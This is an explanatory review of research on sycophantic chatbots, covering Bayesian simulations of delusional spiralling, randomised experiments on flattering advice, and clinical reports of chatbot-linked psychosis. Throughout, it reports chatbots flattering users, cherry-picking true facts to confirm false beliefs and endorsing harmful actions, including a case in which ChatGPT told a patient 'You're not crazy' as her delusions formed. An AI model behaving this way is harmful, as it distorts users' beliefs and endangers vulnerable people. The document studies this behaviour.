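Researchers cannot rerun the conversations in the chat logs to see what would have happened with less flattery, but in a simulation they can change the amount of flattery and keep everything else the same. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user follows the laws of probability exactly, so careless or wishful thinking cannot explain any false belief she ends up with.

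### How evidence changes a belief

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A belief of 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 99 per cent has odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' rule tells a rational person how to change the odds when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

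Chandra and colleagues give the example of a user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. A news item about vaccines is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. An alarming item therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and a reassuring item divides them by 1.5.

The user's belief starts at 50 per cent, and one alarming item raises it to 60. An alarming item and a reassuring one cancel out, so only the difference between their numbers matters. With eleven more alarming items than reassuring ones, the odds are about 86 to 1, or 98.9 per cent. With twelve more, they are about 130 to 1, or just over 99 per cent.

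### One round of conversation

Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times in ten and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which may be alarming or reassuring.
3. The chatbot decides what to report. Sometimes it flatters her by reporting whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. At other times it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random.
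4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot flatters her in a given round. When it does, it flatters her opinion whether she says vaccines are safe or dangerous, and it isn't trying to convince her that they are dangerous. A catastrophic spiral occurs if she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim at any point within 100 rounds.

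Chandra and colleagues first simulated a trusting user, who assumes the chatbot is always impartial. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They then tested two remedies, separately and together: limiting the chatbot to true facts, and warning the user that it might be sycophantic. The table shows when catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an always impartial chatbot.

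| | Trusting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot that may invent facts** | At every π from 0.1 up, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1 | At π from 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
| **Chatbot limited to true facts** | From π = 0.1, but less often than when it may invent facts | At every π from 0.2 up |

Even an impartial chatbot occasionally misleads the user, because the news can by chance be alarming for a long time. With these numbers, the probability of this is below 0.8 per cent.

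Flattery adds a feedback loop. If b is the trusting user's belief in the false claim, the probability that the next message supports that claim is:

π × b + (1 − π) × 0.4

Suppose that π is 0.5. While the user is undecided, the next message supports the false claim 45 per cent of the time. That rises to 50 per cent when her belief in the claim reaches 60 per cent, and to 65 per cent when her belief reaches 90 per cent. Likewise, the more she believes the truth, the more often the messages support it. The simulated users therefore tended to split into two groups, one confident of the truth and the other confident of the falsehood.

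The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of made-up facts. At π = 0.5, this chatbot's messages support the false claim 45 per cent of the time whatever the user believes, so there is no feedback loop. It caused some spirals, but at every π above 0 it caused fewer than the flattering chatbot did.

### Why true facts can mislead

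A chatbot limited to true facts can still choose which of its two facts to report. Since vaccines are safe in the simulation, both facts are reassuring 36 per cent of the time, both are alarming 16 per cent of the time, and there is one of each the remaining 48 per cent of the time. If the chatbot reported both facts in a mixed pair, they would cancel out and the user's belief would not change, but a sycophantic chatbot reports only the one that supports her belief.

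When she says that vaccines are dangerous, such a chatbot can therefore find a true alarming fact 64 per cent of the time. She believes the facts are selected at random, in which case 40 per cent would be alarming if vaccines were safe and 60 per cent if they were dangerous. As long as she keeps voicing the false claim, the facts she sees resemble those she would expect if it were true. Checking each message for accuracy would reveal no errors.

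Even when a chatbot looks up sources and cites them, the citations can show that a statement is true but not what the chatbot left out.

### Why moderate flattery can fool a warned user

The warned user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its messages, but not how often it flatters. At first she treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and in each round she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about π.

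She gives little weight to agreement from a chatbot that may invent facts. At the start, a message that supports the opinion she has just stated multiplies the odds that the opinion is true by only 1.14, because flattery could explain the message. A message that contradicts her still counts in full, because only an impartial reply would disagree with her. If she knew that π was 0.9, an agreeing message would multiply the odds by only 1.02, and she would need more than 200 of them to be 99 per cent sure.

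The user can also detect an extremely sycophantic chatbot. While she is undecided, she voices both opinions, and the chatbot supports whichever she has just voiced. She learns to ignore it, and her confidence in either opinion stays near 50 per cent, so she avoids delusion but does not learn the truth. A moderately sycophantic chatbot contradicts her often enough to seem independent, so when it agrees, she cannot tell whether it is flattering her or she is right.

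Combining the two remedies had an unexpected drawback. A chatbot limited to true facts misled a warned user more than one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. Another possible reason is that even if this chatbot flatters in every round, it needs a real fact to support the user's view, so its agreement still multiplies the odds that she is correct by 1.31. She is therefore right to keep listening, but an unlucky run of facts sometimes misleads her.

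### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user to the judge in a well-known economics example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In the example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

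Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. When the judge sees that result, the chance of guilt is exactly 50 per cent, so she convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

The comparison is loose because the prosecutor wants one particular outcome and cannot hide a result once he has it, whereas the chatbot has no preferred conclusion and picks its facts after seeing them. But both cases show that a strategy can still influence a person who knows about it.

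The same mathematics also limits how often the warned user can become confident of something false. The judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all the cases, has to equal the 30 per cent she started with, and it does, because she ends at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40. A similar rule applies to the warned user. If her understanding of the chatbot is correct, she can be wrong in at most one in a hundred of the cases where she becomes 99 per cent sure. Starting from 50 per cent, her risk of a catastrophic spiral is therefore at most about 1 per cent, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The published charts fit this limit. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, their scale runs to 1.5 per cent for warned users and to 60 per cent for trusting ones.

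The large effects in the paper therefore come from users who reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. The warning works very well in the model, where it includes the chatbot's exact strategy and the user calculates without error. Real warnings are far less informative, including the notice, now required by some laws, that the user is talking to software. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling.

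### Technological folie à deux

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model has no psychological weaknesses. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier, non-mathematical theory in which such weaknesses are central. Its title refers to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

In their account, a user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot adapts its reply to it. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable and caring outsider, grows more certain and writes a more suspicious message, which shapes the next reply. The user may also become attached to the chatbot and see less of other people, who might have questioned the belief.

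Some people would be more vulnerable than others. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a companion that cannot reject them, and loneliness can lead to longer conversations. The article also suggests that seeing the chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to influence, but the evidence for this is limited. In one study it cites, people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less.

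The 2025 preprint of *Technological folie à deux* illustrates the loop with 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides. Each began with a worker who suspected colleagues of deliberately leaving them out of a lunch. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (a coefficient of 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's (0.37). This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to show various degrees of paranoia and some of the chatbots to reinforce it, so the instructions produced part of the loop. The researchers describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

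The name has also drawn criticism. In a classic folie à deux, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them who is not psychotic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot cannot be the psychotic partner and calls the comparison "more figurative than accurate". Dohnány and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by explaining that they used a chatbot's "beliefs" as shorthand for the role it plays. The criticism affects the name more than the theory, since a feedback loop does not require the chatbot to be ill.

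The theory and the Bayesian model are compatible. The model shows that a loop can form even when the user is not vulnerable, but vulnerability could still make it start sooner or develop faster. Both may underestimate the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages, which was the largest average influence that Mehta and colleagues found in the chat logs. The chatbot in the Bayesian model responds only to the user's latest opinion and does not build on its own earlier messages. If Mehta and colleagues are right, making a chatbot less sycophantic may not be enough to stop a spiral that is already in its conversation history.

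### Testing the assumptions

The simulated user starts out giving the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, but few people would give even odds to the idea that they have overturned mathematics. If she started at one chance in a thousand, she would need 29 more messages for the claim than against it to reach the same confidence, instead of 12. She would also hardly ever voice the claim, so the sycophantic chatbot in this model would mostly agree with her doubts and so protect her from the false belief. But real chatbots can introduce ideas that the user has not raised, as Micky Small says ChatGPT did with her past lives. A single yes-or-no claim also cannot represent how Brooks's theory grew from a remark about dimensions into a threat to the world's encryption.

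The strength of the loop also depends on how the user states her opinions. Someone who is 60 per cent convinced of a claim might assert it every time, which would strengthen the loop, or ask a neutral question, which would give the chatbot less to agree with. The model treats every message as new evidence, but real chatbots often repeat a point in different words. An ideal Bayesian would give the repetition no weight, though a tired person might.

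The simulated user has no friends, books or search engine, and everything she learns comes from the chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) add further evidence and a liking for flattery in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. They track H, the logarithm of the odds of the false claim, so that zero means undecided and a positive number means leaning towards delusion. For a user with no initial leaning, and leaving out random fluctuations, their equation becomes:

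rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H) − E

The first term is the push from flattery. Its strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery, so the push disappears if either is zero. The second term is the user's tendency to return to doubt. Its strength depends on r, and the sinh function makes it grow steeply as H moves away from zero. E is the strength of the evidence against the false claim.

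Without that evidence, the user drifts back to being undecided as long as a is less than 2r. Above this threshold, being undecided becomes unstable, and a slight leaning is enough to send the user towards a lasting belief on one side or the other. Enough evidence can remove the deluded state. If r is 0.5, E must exceed about 0.33 when a is 1.5 and about 0.90 when a is 2, so increasing flattery by a third nearly triples the evidence needed.

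In this model the evidence still reaches the user through the chatbot, which can strengthen the loop by choosing sources that suit her view. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sources. They also suggest that users who are still undecided start several separate conversations, lean slightly in a different direction in each, and see whether the chatbot agrees every time. Nobody has measured a, r or E in real people.

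Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out emotion. A message affects the user only as evidence, so being called a genius affects her only if it bears on the claim. The model therefore represents agreement with factual claims much better than social sycophancy. The researchers acknowledge that it omits the long hours and the withdrawal from friends seen in many real cases.

They also argue that people could not resist a sycophantic chatbot better than their ideal reasoner does. This is doubtful, because a stubborn person who ignores every message cannot spiral, though they cannot learn anything either, and a bored person may leave after a few messages.

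### What needs human data

The simulations show that flattery can lead a user to false certainty even if she reasons flawlessly, as long as she trusts the chatbot and has no other source. They don't measure how often this happens. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots, but they chose their parameters arbitrarily, so nobody can use the simulated rates to estimate how many ChatGPT users are affected.

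The real sycophancy rate is unknown. The researchers roughly estimate it at 50 to 70 per cent for leading models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that those tests used medical and mathematical questions. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases, but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot flatters someone during weeks of conversation about a personal theory.

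People's reactions to flattery are another unknown. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed it became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. Their simulated user can respond only by becoming more sceptical.

Batista and Griffiths analysed a similar problem and tested it on people. In their model, a chatbot takes a user's guess about a rule and produces examples that fit the guess. Each user becomes surer of their own guess, but the share of users who favour each rule stays the same on average, so the group gets no closer to the truth. In their experiment with 557 people, 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 discovered a hidden number rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples of it. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices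 more accurate on average where there was a correct answer. This need not contradict Chandra and colleagues, in whose simulations a moderately sycophantic chatbot can also lead users to the truth, because some of its replies are impartial.

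## Randomised experiments with flattering chatbots

The user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations could respond to flattery only by recalculating probabilities, but real people can also feel understood, take offence or stop listening. Several teams have studied how people respond by randomly assigning them to chatbots that either flatter them or do not. These experiments deal with quarrels, everyday dilemmas and politics, which are very different from cosmic missions, but they can show whether flattery changes what people think.

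### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 language models with human judges. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. Another language model picked out the replies that clearly approved or clearly did not approve of what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers calculated the share of these replies that approved.

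The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Its charts show that this figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's actions in 39 per cent of cases and the models did so in about 87 per cent. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models at only 58 per cent.

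The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases, though they seldom told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

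In the third test, the models received 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They approved in 47 per cent of the replies that took a side. The median model took a side in only 1,432 replies, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to Science. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too. A friend might well have sided with the Reddit writer. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and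 a neutral outsider. They argued that strangers with no stake in the conflict were a sensible comparison for a product that many users consider objective, and added that judgements from paid online workers had given similar results. They left open whether close friends would have approved as often as the models.

### Quarrels, imagined and real

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit posts. Each read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or took the community's view that they were in the wrong.

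In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to approve of the user's actions and the other to disapprove. The Decoder describes two of these conversations about not inviting a sibling to a family event. The sycophantic version supported the decision, while the other called it unjustified and asked the user to consider the sibling's point of view.

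Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and disapproving versions, with percentages relative to the average in the disapproving group.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
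|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own conflicts. In their written messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic advice. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

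A one-point difference means more when most people give similar answers than when their answers vary widely. Researchers therefore often calculate Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If d is 0, a random person from either group has a 50 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other. With the usual bell-shaped spread of answers, the chance that a random person from the group with the higher average scores higher is about 56 per cent when d is 0.2, 64 per cent when it is 0.5 and 71 per cent when it is 0.8.

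The margins of error published for the live chat imply a d of roughly 0.6 for participants' belief that they were right, which is a substantial effect for eight rounds of conversation. The effect on willingness to repair was small, with a d of roughly 0.3, and it reflects only what people said they would do, since nobody checked whether they later apologised.

Nobody established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chat either. Some participants may have behaved well, and for them the approving chatbot was right and the disapproving one unfair. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot's stance influences people, while the imagined dilemmas come closer to showing that it can mislead them.

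### Tone, source and warning labels

The first experiment also varied whether the replies sounded warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers kept the advice the same and changed only its style, so this is consistent with the finding that training a model for warmth makes it more sycophantic. The result suggests that making a chatbot sound colder would do little if it still approved of everything.

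In the second experiment, AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and thought the advice was better, but the sycophantic reply influenced them about as much whichever source they were told it came from. It had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, although this comparison was not randomised.

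Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a more specific notice would help. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same kind of sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat, saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

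The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective it seemed, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not make people feel less understood, and they did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The stronger warnings may still have had a small benefit. They reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with margins of error that included reductions of up to about 0.2. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth detecting, so they could not rule out a useful effect. But even a reduction of 0.2 would be about a third of the gap between the two chatbots in the earlier live chat.

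A warning worked much better in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The simulated user who was warned knew exactly how the chatbot chose its messages and had no feelings for it to soothe. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their labels did not change that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that a chatbot is flattering them.

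### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 American adults for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One was a three-week trial, which could show what happens when people keep going back for advice, unlike a single conversation about a quarrel.

The first study asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d of 0.77 and 0.64). In the second, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more emotionally supported and more recognised for their strengths than people who talked to a neutral one (d of 0.54 and 0.73). They did not rate its information as more useful.

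In the third study, participants named a person they would normally ask for advice and then talked to one of the chatbots. Those with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough (0.26). The study measured these expectations but did not track the participants' real conversations with that person.

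For the three-week trial, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups were to have twelve conversations, four a week, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be doing something unwise, because validation was most likely to matter there. About 16 per cent of people in the chatbot groups did not finish the twelve conversations.

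Three of the four main outcomes chosen in advance showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People in both groups felt about equally well understood by other humans and were about equally willing to admit that they might be wrong. Those in the sycophantic group were not significantly more likely to rate themselves above the average person (d = 0.06). They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above the particular people in their lives (d = 0.11), but this could easily be due to chance.

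The fourth outcome was whether people would rather ask the chatbot or someone close to them for advice. Both groups still preferred people, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot (d = 0.19). By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family.

Satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). At that effect size, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. They found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot reduced the time people spent with others.

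Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to lower satisfaction. The researchers assigned the chatbots but not the gap, so this explanation is less certain than the difference between the groups.

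### Neutral, challenging or no chatbot

Suppose the café owner asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister. A sycophantic chatbot says yes, a challenging one points out flaws in her reasoning, and a neutral one describes both sides without choosing. If she ends up a point more confident with the first than with the second, approval may have raised her confidence, criticism may have lowered it, or both. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one measures the effect of approval, and comparing the challenging one with the neutral one measures the effect of criticism.

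| Compared with | What the comparison can show | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| A disapproving or challenging chatbot | How much the chatbot's stance matters | Cheng and colleagues; the three-week trial |
| A neutral chatbot | What active agreement adds | The three-week trial and its shorter studies |
| No chatbot | Whether people would be better off not asking | The first and last surveys of the three-week trial |

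The measured effect of a sycophantic chatbot seems to depend on what it is compared with. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Part of the large gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves. The size of that part is not yet known, because the studies used different questions and instructions.

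A neutral chatbot is also hard to build. Cheng and colleagues did not include one because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. For the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o write an ordinary answer, then used a second step to remove any validating language. If some approval still came across, the comparison would understate the effect of flattery.

The comparison with no chatbot was the most limited because that group completed only the surveys at the beginning and end, but the researchers measured social satisfaction during the trial. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 therefore cannot show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

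### Which chatbot people prefer

In all three experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent better. In the live chat, participants were also 13 per cent more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. They often called it "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. If users judged replies the same way when clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, their ratings would give developers a reason to train chatbots for approval.

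But it is unsurprising that people prefer approval to disapproval. In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then said which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it had given the most objective advice.

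Nearly half of the participants therefore chose a chatbot that did not simply agree with them. They had exchanged only three rounds of messages with each chatbot, too few to judge whether its advice was good. In a smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot (average rating 5.49) at least as much as one that reinforced their opinions (5.17). They gave a chatbot that opposed them an average of 4.56. Developers may be able to reduce flattery without losing users' trust, provided the chatbot does not constantly contradict them instead.

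### Politics and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Most participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and they considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

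Extreme views are not necessarily wrong, and most political questions have no agreed correct answer. But the researchers also traced the change in views to a one-sided selection of facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which a chatbot that reported only true facts could still mislead people by choosing which ones to mention. Removing the compliments from such a chatbot might make it less pleasant but no less persuasive.

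The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This is the closest any of these experiments came to a claim of special status, though it falls far short of believing that one has been chosen. The three-week trial found no significant effect of this kind when it compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Its participants discussed personal decisions rather than politics, and it measured self-ratings at the end of the three weeks rather than after a brief conversation. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, and flattery's effect on self-image may fade quickly.

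### Assigned chatbots and chosen hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, so the experiment is about dependence and loneliness rather than flattery itself.

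The first version of the paper reported several effects of these assignments, such as less loneliness and emotional dependence among people using voice than among those using text. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report detecting no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

The remaining finding is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. The researchers adjusted for participants' scores at the beginning, but that can't account for events during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Random assignment doesn't rule out such explanations, because participants decided how much to use ChatGPT.

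The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month may have had another cause, such as a holiday or a change of season. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by asking some heavy users to cut down and comparing them with others who carried on.

### Delusions, longer use and minors

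None of these experiments measured delusions, but they support one step in the proposed explanation of delusional spirals by showing that a chatbot's agreement can make ordinary adults surer of themselves than its disagreement does. In the three-week trial, effects on the main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks or more prior trust in AI advice. However, the researchers had not set out to recruit people prone to psychosis or mania, so little can be inferred from these averages about how such people would respond.

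An average can also hide a few severe cases. The 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction could mean that everyone in the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied, or that 95 per cent were unaffected and the other 5 per cent lost 3.8 points each. A trial large enough to detect a small average effect may still include too few people to detect a rare but serious one.

Participants in the month-long experiment also used chatbots far less than Allan Brooks did. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month. Brooks spent some 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, or about 14 hours a day.

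The chatbots in the three-week trial also had no memory of earlier conversations. This made the groups easier to compare, but it meant that a chatbot couldn't build on claims it had made in earlier conversations. A longer trial with memory might find stronger effects, or it might find that people get used to the flattery. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, but their mood after each conversation and their certainty stayed level or declined slightly.

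The experiments provide even less evidence about minors, since the participants in the two longest trials were all adults and those in the month-long one were 40 on average. A fourteen-year-old who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may have less experience to judge its answer by, but none of these studies tested whether that makes the chatbot's approval more persuasive.

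## Psychosis, suicide risk and dependence: clinical reports and company figures

In 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no verified cases. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis? This scientist predicted AI-induced delusions*, he reasoned that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, creates a mental conflict that could set off psychosis, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He made up examples of what patients might come to believe, such as that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot, or that they had devised a plan with it to save the planet. Chatbot users and their relatives have since sent him numerous accounts, as Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports, and he has called on clinicians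 to publish the cases they see.

### From a hypothesis to patient records

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports what their university, UCSF (2026), describes as probably the first clinical case of its kind in a peer-reviewed journal. The patient, Ms A., was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. Badly short of sleep after a spell on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night she gave it details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT told her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life, and as she grew more convinced it wrote,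 "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that she could communicate with her brother.

Ms A.'s delusions cleared with an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days, but they returned three months later. She had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant medication and lost sleep while travelling. Any of these may have contributed to the relapse, and the case can't show which did. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot, but they concluded from the chat log of the first episode that ChatGPT had helped those delusions to form.

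In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 cases reported in the press. They propose a typical path in which someone starts by using the chatbot for practical tasks, comes to trust it, becomes absorbed in one theme and acts on a delusion. Pierre and colleagues point out that in press cases, a careful clinical interview might have uncovered an earlier illness, drug use or lack of sleep.

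Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Two researchers read the 181 matching notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of them, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. Clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the total includes only cases that patients mentioned and staff wrote down. Østergaard calls it "the tip of the iceberg", and he may be right, but a search of existing notes cannot show how many cases were never recorded.

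*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger American search that added comparison groups. The researchers started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted the 73 they found into three groups.

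| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | AI appeared in a delusion, no recorded chatbot use | Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| Had taken psychiatric medication | 89% | 86% | 94% |

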